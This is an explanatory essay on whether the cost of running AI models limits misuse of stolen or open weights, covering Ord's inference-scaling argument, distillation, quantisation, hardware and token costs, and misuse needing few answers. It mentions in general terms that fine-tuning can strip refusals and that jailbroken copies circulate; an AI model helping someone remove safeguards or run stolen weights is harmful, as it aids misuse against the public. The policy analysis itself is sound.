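# High inference cost as a barrier to misuse of stolen or open AI model weights

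## The claim that running costs limit misuse

One argument in AI security and policy is that a very capable AI model may be so expensive to run that a criminal, terrorist group or hostile state could do little with a copy, whether they stole it or downloaded it after the developer published it. The argument is relevant to how much AI companies and governments should spend on guarding models against theft, and to whether developers should publish powerful models for anyone to use. Several writers made this argument in early 2025, soon after OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had shown that its newest models answered better when they used more computing power on each question.

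### Weights, inference and tokens

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next word in huge amounts of text, and after each prediction the training program adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and, in newer models, work through long problems. The developer pays for training once, and anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model without the developer.

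Inference is the process of running a trained model to get answers. The model produces text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of one. Every token takes computing, so providers quote prices per million tokens. Inference costs grow with every question, while the cost of training stays the same however many people use the model.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at the University of Oxford and the main proponent of the argument, compared pre-training and inference to an employee's education and work in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Pre-training is like sending the employee through school and university, and inference is like the time the employee then spends on a job. The employee will write a better report for a client in a hundred minutes than in ten, because there is time to draft, criticise and rearrange it. The company could also give the same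 report to ten employees and have an eleventh pick the best version. Developers use both methods with AI models, and spending more computing on each task to get better answers is called inference scaling.

In 2024 OpenAI published a chart of the effect for o1, its first "reasoning" model, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports Ord's reading of the chart, that using a hundred times more computing per question raised the score from around 20% to around 80%. The chart's computing axis is logarithmic, and each tenfold increase added roughly 30 points.

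### Closed, open and stolen models

With a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, the developer keeps the weights and sells access. A misuser needs no hardware and pays a subscription or a price per token. But every request passes through the developer's computers, where the developer can monitor use, limit its rate and shut down accounts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, describes these controls and acknowledges that they don't stop all misuse. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it a little further), which can override its guardrails.

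Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot see who runs it or for what purpose, or recall it. Training the model on a small number of harmful examples can undo its built-in refusals. Tse and colleagues point out that most misusers would not have to do this themselves, because one competent team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered copy for people without that skill to download.

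Like someone who downloads an open model, a thief who steals weights can run the model unsupervised and remove its safeguards. But the thief first has to get a very large file out of a guarded data centre, and may then lack the ready-made software and bypass tools that people make for popular open models.

A free copy of a model still costs money to run, whether the weights were stolen or openly released. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws with AI, says that users of open weights pay for computing, engineering, maintenance, and checking the output instead of paying a provider's fee. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, assumes nearly the opposite, that a competitor who takes a model can reuse it or sell access to it "at negligible marginal cost".

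Both claims can be right because they apply to different people. A rival company has chips, engineers and paying customers, so it can cover the running costs from revenue. A terrorist group has no customers and must find the money elsewhere. The CloakLM assumption fits theft for commercial use, but it is a poor guide to what most misusers would face with a model that is expensive to run.

### Ord's argument

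*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, February 2025) starts from news reports that AI companies had seen disappointing returns from pre-training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Ord asks what would happen if the compute used for training stayed at about the GPT-4 level while the compute used to run models rose 100-fold.

In that scenario, a thief who takes the newest weights saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. Ord estimates that better algorithms and chips cut this cost about fourfold each year, so after two years the stolen weights save about a sixteenth of the original amount. The thief also has to pay for every answer the model generates. At anything like the scale at which today's leading models are used, running the model would make up most of the total cost.

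The share of a developer's costs that a thief avoids by stealing a model's weights depends on how training and running costs compare. If T is the training bill, r the cost of running one task and n the number of tasks, the developer pays T + rn. The thief pays rn plus the cost of the theft, and so avoids the fraction T / (T + rn) of the developer's total. *Scaling inference*, a January 2025 LessWrong post by Ryan Kidd, cites an Epoch AI analysis according to which the leading companies will probably spend similar amounts on training and on running their models. If T equals rn, a thief who runs as many tasks as the developer avoids half the total. If r is a hundred times higher and T and n are unchanged, the thief avoids 1/101 of the new total, or about 1%.

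The result is sensitive to the starting point. If training had initially made up 99% of the total, the thief would still avoid about half after the same hundredfold rise. The result is even more sensitive to n, because the large running bill in this calculation covers serving all of a company's customers, and a misuser with a dozen questions would pay a tiny part of it.

Ord draws the same conclusion for open-weight models. When a model's ability comes from pre-training, a developer who publishes it gives users the benefit of all the computing used to train it. If the ability comes from running the model for longer, users have to supply their own computing power, and the amount they need grows tenfold, then a hundredfold. Open models would therefore become less useful to honest users and less of a risk for spreading dangerous abilities.

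Ord illustrates the scale with the day a new model is ready, when the chips that trained it become free to run it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated that they could run "millions" of copies. If the model owes its ability to a hundredfold increase in computing at use, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, and so handle only 1% as many tasks at once, as they could with an equally able model that relied on pre-training instead. Ord adds in a footnote that the chips could equally run the same number of copies a hundred times more slowly. Amodei estimates that current systems work 10 to 100 times faster than people, so a hundredfold slowdown could leave them slower than a person.

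If running a model takes 100 times as much compute per copy as running its pre-trained version, a thief whose stolen or rented hardware could have run a thousand copies of the pre-trained version could run only ten copies of the more demanding model.

### The price of the first human-level systems

The same reasoning applies to human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. Ord thinks that if the older trend had continued, the first such systems would probably have cost much less than the people whose work they matched, and companies would have put them to work at once. Each further tenfold increase in the computing used to run a system can raise its running cost by up to ten times. Human-level systems may therefore cost more than human labour for a period after they are first developed.

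Toby Ord gave rough numbers for this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Each generation of OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more computing than the one before. If transformative ability needs two more such steps, and both have to come from inference scaling, each use would cost 10,000 times more than it otherwise would have. A system that was on course to cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour, and for a while only a few buyers would have a reason to use it.

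Some evidence suggests that AI can cost more than human labour. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord read hourly costs off a chart from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. The chart put a human software engineer at about $120 an hour at best. On tasks at the limit of its ability, which take a person about an hour and a half, OpenAI's o3 cost $350 for each hour of human work it replaced, and it failed half of those tasks. On the tasks that suited it best, o3 cost only $40 an hour. xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its best point and $13 an hour where its performance began to level off.

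A model does seem to become much more expensive per hour as it nears the limit of its ability. The comparison with wages is weaker. It rests on one or two models, and Ord himself was puzzled by how high the OpenAI figures were. Judging by METR's page, those prices still seemed to be estimates, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower.

### Whether the ability sits in the weights

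The claim that running costs limit misuse depends on how much of a model's ability comes from the computing spent on each use. Ord's *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* splits the improvement from reasoning training into two parts. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the training raised the score by 6 percentage points when the model used no more computing than before. It also taught the model to make good use of chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long, which added another 28 points. So 82% of the gain came from extra computing that the user must pay for with every question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, most of the gain also came from longer reasoning, which took more than ten times the computing per use.

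These figures support the claim that running costs matter, but the weights still have value. Gaining the 28 points requires weights trained to reason for that long. Ord told 80,000 Hours that without such training, a model that writes ten times more text becomes incoherent. He accepts that a thief would therefore get some advantage from the newest weights.

A larger problem for the argument is that the developer can pay the running costs in advance through distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually a larger or more expensive one. A developer can have one model reason at length over many problems, then train a second model to give the finished answers directly. Anyone who steals the second model's weights gets the results of that reasoning without paying for it.

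Ord treats this as the other main possibility, and his example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It repeatedly used a long search through possible moves to improve its play, then trained its network to play that way without the search. After 29 million games against itself, the full system was rated 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. With the search switched off, it was still rated 3,055. A thief with the network's weights and a very modest computer would have had a professional-strength Go player.

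Nobody knows how well the full cycle transfers to language models. In the interview, Ord put the chance of the literal procedure working at perhaps 10%, though he thought something like it had a substantial chance. Single rounds of distillation already work, and Epoch AI counts them among the reasons smaller, cheaper models catch up with larger ones. A commenter writing as gwern argued under Kidd's post that if a new model costs 1,000 times more to deploy, its developer has every reason to hold it back, keep training on its outputs, and release something that costs 100 times more, then 10 times, then no more than before. On that account, only the cheap model would be available to steal or download. This seems to me the most serious technological objection, and Ord's February conclusions about weights cover only the case in which the extra computing goes into deployment.

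### Leicht's version

Kidd argues in his post that a terrorist group that stole a leading model would struggle to find the money or hardware to get much output from it, and that between states, the one with the most chips and power would have the advantage. But he also notes that a model that relies on running for a long time can be a smaller file, which is easier to smuggle out of a data centre.

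Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI, considers misuse by people who do not steal model weights. In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, a post from the months after OpenAI announced o3, he observes that most misuse scenarios involve malicious people with limited resources. They would gladly run a free model on their own machine or use a jailbroken copy (one with its safeguards defeated) that somebody else hosts, but they would not generally spend heavily on AI infrastructure. If the best answers require a large cluster of chips, both options would give them only weaker answers, and to use a leading model they would have to go through one of the few services with clusters big enough to run it.

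Those services work hard to prevent jailbreaks, governments can regulate them and hold them liable, and they have a strong commercial interest in not becoming a tool for criminals. In Leicht's version of the argument, high running costs make misuse more expensive and also push poorly funded misusers towards companies that can monitor them and cut them off.

The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that supervision works, and Tse and colleagues note that people have already misused closed models through their public interfaces. The second is that it is hard to rent a cluster, or find a careless company that sells access to an open model, without attracting attention. Leicht claims only short-term relief. He expects costs to fall far enough for decentralised misuse to return, and warns lawmakers against writing exemptions for open models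 in the meantime.

### Four premises

Ord, Kidd and Leicht lean on different parts of the same argument. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Running the model is expensive.
2. The harm needs a lot of running.
3. The misuser cannot pay.
4. The cost stays high.

All four premises can be checked. Checking the first means looking up what providers charge per million tokens and working out the minimum equipment needed to run a given model. The second depends on how many answers a particular crime requires, which will vary enormously. High-volume misuse needs many copies of a model or long continuous running, while low-volume misuse, such as expert advice on a single project, needs few answers. Checking the third means comparing the resulting cost with the budgets of real groups, and checking the fourth means tracking the price of a fixed level of ability from year to year.

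The premises must all hold for the same misuser, harm and time. High running costs are no obstacle to a harm that takes only an afternoon of questions, or to a state with its own data centres. If the argument fails in one case, it can still hold in others. A gang might be unable to afford to run ten thousand copies of a model to commit fraud, but easily able to afford to ask it for one good piece of advice.

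The document from Concordia AI and Z.AI gives some independent support to the third premise of the cost argument. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse open weights into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with money and computing comparable to a model developer's. They judge that the risk of misuse of the largest open models is concentrated in the last group, because these models take substantial computing and expertise to run and adapt. However, they give no cost estimates, and Z.AI itself publishes open-weight models. They still recommend stricter capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

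The fourth premise looks the weakest at first, because Epoch AI, in its reply to Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. But Ord, who never claimed that the initial high price would last, argued that the pace of the fall, rather than the date training ends, would determine when each new group of users could afford the system.

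Ord softened the second premise in a revised version of the essay, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025), which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in October 2025. The revision says that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights and "somewhat" reduce the benefits and risks of open models, where the February version had no such qualifier. Ord made the change because some misusers need high performance on only a small number of tasks. He also raised the level of the supposed plateau in training from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A thief in the October scenario therefore gets a better model, and if the plateau keeps rising, stolen weights will keep gaining value, which the scenario rules out.

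All the measurements behind the argument come from existing models, such as o1, o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5, so any conclusion about the weights of a human-level model is a long extrapolation. Nobody knows yet whether such a model will get its ability mainly from training or from long running, how many of its gains the developer will have distilled into the weights, or how far its running cost can fall. "Human-level" is also hard to define, since AI systems far outdo people at some tasks and lag at others. Ord therefore suggests asking, for one job at a time, whether the first system that does the job better than a person costs more or less than the person's wage. He told 80,000 Hours that he had written the original piece within a week of noticing the shift, and that he would not want to tell people what to do based on a small amount of thinking by one person.

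## What it costs to run a stolen or open model

Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights faces a running bill with three parts. The hardware floor is the least equipment on which the model will run at all, and memory mostly sets it. The price per token depends on what that equipment costs per hour and how many tokens it produces in the hour. The number of tokens per task depends on how hard the task is and how long the user lets the model work on it. Once the user has suitable equipment,

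cost of a task = tokens used × price per token.

Mistral Large 4 is a good worked example because people can download it or buy access to it. The French company Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 29 October that the company had put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, after three more weeks of training.

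### The hardware floor

Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights, of which 52 billion are active for any one token (Mistral, 2026). It is a mixture of experts, meaning that it contains specialised sub-networks called experts. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, there are 128 of them, and each step uses four plus one that all tokens share. The choice of experts changes from token to token, so the machine has to keep all 1.05 trillion parameters ready even though it uses only about 5% of them at a time.

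The memory a model needs is

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory.

At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, Large 4's 1.05 trillion parameters would take 525 GB. Lautier's article *Mistral Large 4*, on the French site Mac4Ever, puts the official 4-bit version at about 610 GB, or 4.6 bits per parameter. The extra space is probably due to the format. The chipmaker NVIDIA says the 4-bit format it used for Mistral's previous large model includes 8-bit scaling factors alongside the 4-bit numbers.

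Working memory, called the KV cache, holds the intermediate results for the conversation so far, so the model does not have to reprocess all the earlier text for every new token. It grows with the length of the conversation. ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, an online calculator's entry for the predecessor model, lists the cache at 352 KB per token. A conversation of 8,000 tokens therefore needs about 3 GB, and one of 256,000 tokens, the longest that model accepts, needs about 90 GB. Each conversation needs its own cache.

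Lautier reports that Mistral asks for four of NVIDIA's B200 or B300 chips to run the 4-bit version. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language page of benchmark results, lists the B200 with 180 GB of memory, so four of them hold 720 GB, with about 110 GB left after loading the weights. If Large 4's cache uses as much memory per token as its predecessor's, that is enough for roughly 300,000 tokens of conversation, in one long session or split between many short ones. The examples on Mistral's model card all use eight chips. No Mac on sale has enough memory to hold the official file, since the largest, a Mac Studio, has 512 GB.

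A user without enough memory can still run a model very slowly by leaving part of it on a disk. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed copies of open models, says that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, runs on setups that include a solid-state drive. A fast drive reads roughly 10 GB a second. Large 4 needs about 30 GB of weights for each token, so if all of them came from the drive, each token would take three seconds and a 1,000-token answer 50 minutes. Few people would use a chatbot that slow, but someone might wait that long for the answer to one important question.

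### Quantisation

Quantisation, or storing each weight with fewer bits, is the easiest way to reduce the minimum cost of running a model. Developers usually publish weights with 16 or 8 bits each. An 8-bit weight can take one of 256 values, and a 4-bit weight only one of 16 values. The software rounds each weight to the nearest available value and keeps a scaling factor for each small block of weights, which it uses to return the rounded numbers to about their original size. Halving the bits halves both the memory needed and the data the machine has to read for each token.

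Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, needs fewer chips at lower precision. ApX lists the 16-bit version at 1,334 GB of weights and sixteen NVIDIA H200 chips, which have 141 GB of memory each. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its guide *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* lists eight H200s for the 8-bit version and four B200s for the 4-bit version. The B200 is slightly newer and has more memory than the H200, so the drop from eight chips to four overstates the hardware savings a little.

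Hobbyists compress models much further. Unsloth's 4-bit copy of MiniMax M2.7, a model with 230 billion parameters, takes 108 GB instead of 457 GB, and Unsloth says it runs at about 15 tokens a second on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. Unsloth's *MiniMax M3* describes a 1-bit copy that shrinks a 428-billion-parameter model from 855 GB to 128 GB. For Large 4, Lautier lists Unsloth files of 302 to 378 GB at 2 bits and 233 GB at 1 bit, all small enough for the 512 GB Mac Studio. The 1-bit file averages about 1.8 bits per parameter because Unsloth keeps the layers it considers important at higher precision.

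The loss of quality is harder to measure than the saving in memory. Mistral reports on its model card for the 4-bit version of Large 3 that performance drops on contexts above 64,000 tokens, for which it recommends the 8-bit weights, and drops slightly on image tests. Someone asking short questions would hardly notice the loss, but it would be more noticeable when running an agent, a model that works through many steps and keeps a long record of them.

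There is little evidence of how well models work when compressed to 1 or 2 bits. Lautier found no public measurement of what Large 4 loses. Unsloth demonstrated its 1-bit copy of Kimi K3, a much larger Chinese model, by giving four models a single prompt of its own choosing, which was to create a glass aquarium whose side panel cracks and bursts. It is reasonable to believe that such copies work, but much less reasonable to assume that they keep the skills that would make a frontier model worth stealing.

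### Top speed for one user

Memory also limits how fast the model can write. To produce a token, the chip has to read all the active weights from memory, so

top speed for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token,

where bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second, and the bytes read per token are the active parameters times the bytes per parameter.

To generate each token, Large 4 has to read about 52 billion active parameters from memory, or 26 GB at half a byte each. A server that keeps the model in ordinary memory might move 500 GB a second, which limits it to at most 19 tokens a second. Before the release, Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gave a range of 49 to 52 billion active parameters, and the lower figure would raise the limit to 20. The real 4-bit file uses 4.6 bits per parameter, which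 lowers the limit to between 16 and 17 tokens a second with 52 billion active parameters.

Sixteen tokens a second is about twelve English words a second, several times faster than most people read, and adds up to about 1.4 million tokens a day. If Large 4 used every weight for every token, instead of only some of its experts, the same server would generate about one token a second.

NVIDIA's benchmark page shows that a model can run much faster if it uses only a small part of its weights for each token. On eight B300 chips, Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that uses all its weights for every token, produced 1,971 tokens a second in total. DeepSeek R1, which has more weights but uses only a small part of them for each token, produced 70,326. Part of this 36-fold gap comes from differences between the tests, as the Llama test involves long documents.

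The formula gives an upper limit, and real machines can fall far below it. Unsloth's MiniMax M2.7 file needs about 4.7 GB per token, so a machine with 500 GB/s of bandwidth could in theory reach 100 tokens a second, but Unsloth quotes about 15 for a Mac. Some Macs have less than 500 GB/s of bandwidth, and any machine also spends time on arithmetic, reading the cache and moving data.

### Why a provider pays less per token

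A provider serving thousands of people pays far less per token than a person running the same model alone, because it can process many users' requests together, which is called batching. Suppose a chip needs 50 milliseconds to read the active weights from memory. With one user, it produces one token in that time, and its arithmetic units are mostly idle while the weights load. With a hundred users, if the chip can hold all their working memory, it can read the weights once and use them to calculate a token for each user. It then produces a hundred tokens in only slightly more than 50 milliseconds.

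The gain from larger batches stops growing when the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, or when the users' caches fill the memory. Mixture-of-experts models also need larger batches than older models. In Large 4, each token goes to four of the 128 experts, so each expert handles one token in 32 on average. A batch of 32 users gives each expert about one token, which saves very little because the chip still reads each expert's weights for a single token. The provider needs hundreds or thousands of simultaneous users for each read to serve many of them. Partly for this reason, NVIDIA's software for large installations spreads the experts across a rack of 72 connected chips.

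Even a lone user gets some benefit from batching, because all of a prompt's tokens are available at once and the chip can process them together. The tokens of an answer have to be generated one at a time, since each depends on the one before. This is largely why providers charge less for input than for output. For Large 4, Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens.

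Serving many requests at once greatly lowers the cost per token. In NVIDIA's benchmark list, eight B200s running DeepSeek R1 for many simultaneous requests produce 58,582 tokens a second, or about 7,300 per chip. Unsloth ran its 1-bit Kimi K3 on four B200s for a single conversation and got 36 tokens a second, or 9 per chip. The speeds per chip differ by a factor of about 800. Some of that gap comes from the models, since Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and R1 has far fewer, and some comes from the software, because NVIDIA tuned its software for the benchmark and Unsloth did not. Even if those differences account for a factor of ten, a lone user still pays about 80 times as much per token for the same chips.

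For a well-run provider, electricity is a minor cost. NVIDIA claims that its 72-chip system produces over 5 million tokens a second per megawatt with Mistral Large 3, while giving each user 40 tokens a second. At that rate, one megawatt serves 125,000 users at once, and a million tokens take about 0.06 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than a cent at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is a vendor's figure for its best equipment, but it suggests that most of the cost of a token is the cost of the chips, which the provider spreads over as many users as it can.

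The cost of running a model also depends on engineering skill. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Shows Blackwell Slashing AI Inference Costs By 10X With Open Models* describes customer stories that NVIDIA uses to sell its newer chips. Latitude, which makes a text adventure game, cut its cost per token by 75% by moving to those chips and to 4-bit weights. Sully.ai, which sells clinical documentation software, reported a 90% cut, but it had also switched from closed models to open ones and rebuilt its whole pipeline. HotHardware treats that as a best case. A small group with stolen weights and no inference engineers would get less out of the same hardware.

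### Buying, renting and paying a host

The cost per token on one's own equipment is

price per million tokens = cost per hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600).

A server that generates 16.5 tokens a second produces 59,400 tokens an hour. Mistral sells that many output tokens for about 12 cents. At that speed, a private machine running a single conversation is cheaper than Mistral only if its purchase, electricity and repairs cost less than about 12 cents an hour in total.

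Hardware prices vary widely between sellers and from month to month, so the table uses round, illustrative prices of $20,000 for a server with 500 GB/s of bandwidth and enough memory for the official 4-bit file, and $4 an hour to rent one B200. It leaves out electricity and spreads the server's price over four years of non-stop use. The speed for four rented chips is Unsloth's 36 tokens a second with Kimi K3, a heavier model than Large 4, and the speed for eight busy chips is NVIDIA's result with DeepSeek R1, a lighter one.

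| Way of running the model | Tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens | Ten million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's own service | set by the provider | $2.10 | $21 |
| Bought server, one conversation | 16.5 | about $10 | $20,000 up front, then 7 days of running |
| Four rented B200s, one conversation | 36 | about $120 | about $1,200 over 3 days |
| Eight rented B200s, fully busy | 58,582 | about $0.15 | about $1.50 in 3 minutes |

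Doubling or halving the assumed prices would not change the order of the last three rows. The rented machine is the most expensive option for one conversation and the cheapest at full capacity. Running the model privately therefore saves money only if there is enough parallel work to keep the chips busy.

One person can sometimes supply enough work for a batch. If they generate fifty drafts of the same answer at once to pick the best, the chip reads each weight once for several drafts. A single chain of reasoning fifty times as long doesn't get this saving, because the model has to generate its tokens in order. Two tasks that use the same number of tokens can therefore cost a private user very different amounts.

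Only some misusers can use the cheap option in the first row of the table. Someone who steals a closed model's weights cannot take them to a reputable hosting company, so they have to buy or rent machines and run the model themselves. Someone misusing an open model can pay a host, but gets the host's version of it. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks across three test sets. Someone who has removed those refusals needs a machine to run the altered copy, or a host that will accept it. Large 4's licence also requires a separate agreement before anyone sells access to the model, but a licence will not stop a host that is already breaking the law.

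The table also shows that the minimum hardware requirement is a weak barrier for anyone able to rent chips. Four B200s at $4 an hour each cost $16 an hour. A model with ten times as many parameters as Large 4 would need about 6 TB for its weights at the same precision. That would take around 40 B200s, including some room for working memory, and cost $160 an hour. This is far beyond a home computer, but it is about the hourly rate of a good lawyer. Frontier companies do not generally publish the sizes of their closed models, so outsiders can't tell how well this estimate would apply to a real theft. If human-level AI turns out to be prohibitively expensive to run, the reason will probably be the number of tokens each task takes, not model size alone.

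### Tokens per task

A short factual question takes a few hundred tokens to answer, while agents that write and test software use millions. The scale on Mistral's chart of average token use on the Coding Agent Index, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, goes up to 20 million tokens per task.

Most of these tokens are repeats. At each step the agent sends the model the whole record of the work so far, and the provider, which has kept the KV cache, does not have to process it again. Mistral charges only $0.07 per million for such cached input, a tenth of the normal input price. The cost of a task is then

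cost = new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price.

A coding task might use ten million tokens, made up of nine million cached input tokens, 800,000 new input tokens and 200,000 output tokens (a made-up but plausible split). At Mistral's prices, this would cost $0.63 + $0.56 + $0.42, or about $1.60, while ten million output tokens would cost $21. People running the model privately can also cache input to avoid reprocessing it, if they have enough memory.

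Measured costs fall in the same range. Tom's Hardware lists what Artificial Analysis paid per task to run seven open models through its Intelligence Index, a general benchmark. The costs ranged from $0.13 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro to $2.01 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The preview of Large 4 cost $1.13 at list price.

MiMo and GLM-5.3 scored almost the same, 46 and 45, and have almost the same number of active parameters, 42 billion and 40 billion. Their hardware needs per token must be close, yet one costs fifteen times as much per task as the other, so model size is a poor predictor of cost. The difference must come from the prices their providers charge and the number of tokens each model uses per task.

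Training can also reduce the number of tokens. According to Mistral, the final Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which a model carries out tasks by typing commands, against 28% for the preview, and it used 30% fewer output tokens. On the coding index it scored 48%, a point behind GLM-5.3, with 47% fewer tokens per task. Mistral paid for the extra three weeks of training once, and everyone who downloads the weights now pays less per task as a result. A thief would get the same saving. (How quickly such savings accumulate over the years is a separate matter.)

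These figures are costs per attempt. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, and the user can tell a success from a failure, the average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by p. At 41%, that would be about 2.4 attempts for each success. The formula understates the cost for two reasons. Failures are not independent, so a model that fails a task once will often fail it again, and for some tasks checking the answer costs more than generating it. A user can test a software exploit for almost nothing, but checking a chemical procedure takes a laboratory.

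### How far extra computing can stretch a model

Inference scaling can push the bill far above these figures. Ord gives a rule of thumb for what the extra spending buys, in orders of magnitude, where each order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations. If a user runs it with 10,000 times the normal inference computing, which is four orders of magnitude, the rule adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to the exponent. The model then performs about as well as one trained with 10^26.8 operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The example worried him because laws such as the EU's AI Act use training computing to decide which models need extra scrutiny. A model well under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations could perform like one far above it.

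The 0.7 is a rough middle value. Jones (2021) and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), both cited by Ord, found that ten times more inference often improves a model as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, or 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude. That range puts the model in Ord's example between 10^26 and 10^28.

The same rule gives the extra inference needed to match a stronger model. Suppose a misuser has an older open model and wants it to perform like a newer closed one that took 100 times more computing to pre-train, about the gap between successive GPT generations. Making up those two orders of magnitude takes 2 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9, orders of magnitude of extra inference, which is about 700 times the normal amount. A task that normally costs $1 would cost $700. Across the published range, the multiple could be as low as 100 or as high as 10,000. Many people could afford one $700 task, but ten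 thousand such tasks would cost $7 million.

The rule breaks down at high multiples. Ord notes that many methods of inference scaling reach a plateau, beyond which more computing brings no improvement. In the October version, Ord says this often happens after a few orders of magnitude. A model at the level of GPT-4 given 100,000 times the normal computing might be unable to use most of it. Getting past a plateau takes substantial work by AI researchers, which a thief or criminal group is unlikely to be able to do. Someone with an old model therefore can't reach the frontier just by buying more computing.

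Newer weights tend to have higher plateaus, though. OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and the results had not levelled off. Ord accepts that a thief would gain an advantage from newer weights, and their higher plateaus are part of it.

Ord expects extra inference to help most on tasks that would take a person a long time or slow, methodical reasoning, and whose answers are easy to check, as in some mathematics and programming. A user can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on one hard problem and nothing extra on the rest. Larger pre-training runs, by contrast, tend to produce larger models, which makes every answer more expensive.

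### What the hardest problems cost

Epoch AI's September 2026 runs on the FrontierMath Erdős math problems give an idea of the top of the cost range. Epoch capped each problem at $300 or 72 hours and spent over $220,000 across all attempts. If the cap applied to each attempt separately, Epoch made at least 730 attempts.

The $300 cap is about 265 times the $1.13 that the Large 4 preview cost per task on the Intelligence Index. If both sums went to the same model, Ord's rule implies that the extra spending would be worth about as much as a 50-fold larger pre-training run. The comparison is loose, because the benchmarks differ and the rule may not hold that far. But $300 for three days of work on a hard mathematical problem is much less than a mathematician would charge.

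A private user might hit the time limit long before the spending limit. At Mistral's price, $300 buys about 143 million output tokens. The $20,000 server from the table, running one conversation at 16.5 tokens a second, would need 100 days to produce that many. In 72 hours it would produce about 4.3 million, which Mistral sells for $9. To produce all 143 million in 72 hours, the owner would need more than 30 such servers, or would have to rent faster chips and split the problem into enough parallel attempts to keep them busy.

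## Misuse that needs only a few answers

The main counterargument to the cost barrier is that some misuse needs few tokens, so the total cost stays low. A person who wants expert advice on one dangerous project might ask a few hundred questions, perhaps a few thousand, and could afford the answers even from a model that would be far too expensive for them to run at scale.

### Where the counterargument comes from

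Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made this counterargument before Ord's essays, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that fairly few people would have the skills and computing power to run and modify a highly capable model well. But running a finished model on a small scale takes far less computing than training it, and they thought a few answers might be enough to do serious damage in some domains. Their example was an attacker who needs to find only one critical weakness to disrupt a piece of infrastructure.

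Training the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta published in 2023, cost an estimated $1.7 million to $3.4 million, while a 750-word prompt cost an estimated 0.2 to 6 cents. A user could rent the two chips needed to run the model for about $4 an hour.

Having the weights saves a small user the cost of training. If training cost $1.7 million and a thief asks 1,000 questions at 6 cents each, the thief pays $60 and avoids more than 99.99% of the total cost. Inference would cost as much as training only after about 28 million questions.

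Seger and colleagues called misuse that needs only a few answers conceivable but did not claim that it had happened. They also thought the models of 2023 were arguably not capable enough for the most extreme harms. However, they cited a warning from Anthropic, which had asked biosecurity experts to test its model Claude. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up the misuse of biology compared with the internet alone. It described the effect as "likely small today" and thought larger effects could appear within two to three years.

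The disagreement came up again in online debate in 2025. One side argued that major states will build or steal frontier AI regardless, so the only lasting advantage, or "moat", is a country's computing capacity for inference. Open weights give a weak group a copy of the model but no chips to run it on. The other side replied that giving clear instructions for a weapon and some help with laboratory mistakes would take a trivial amount of computing. The moat argument is about rivalry between states, where the side with more chips can run more AI workers, and has little bearing on one person who needs only a few answers.

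### Why inference scaling can add to the risk

In the October 2025 version of his essay, Ord argued that inference scaling might increase some kinds of misuse. His example is a thief who wants information that would help with getting chemical or biological weapons, and so needs high performance on only a few tasks. If a model gets better when it uses more computing, the thief can spend heavily on those tasks and get dangerous answers that the model would not give in ordinary use. More models then become dangerous, and Ord says the same applies to open-weight models.

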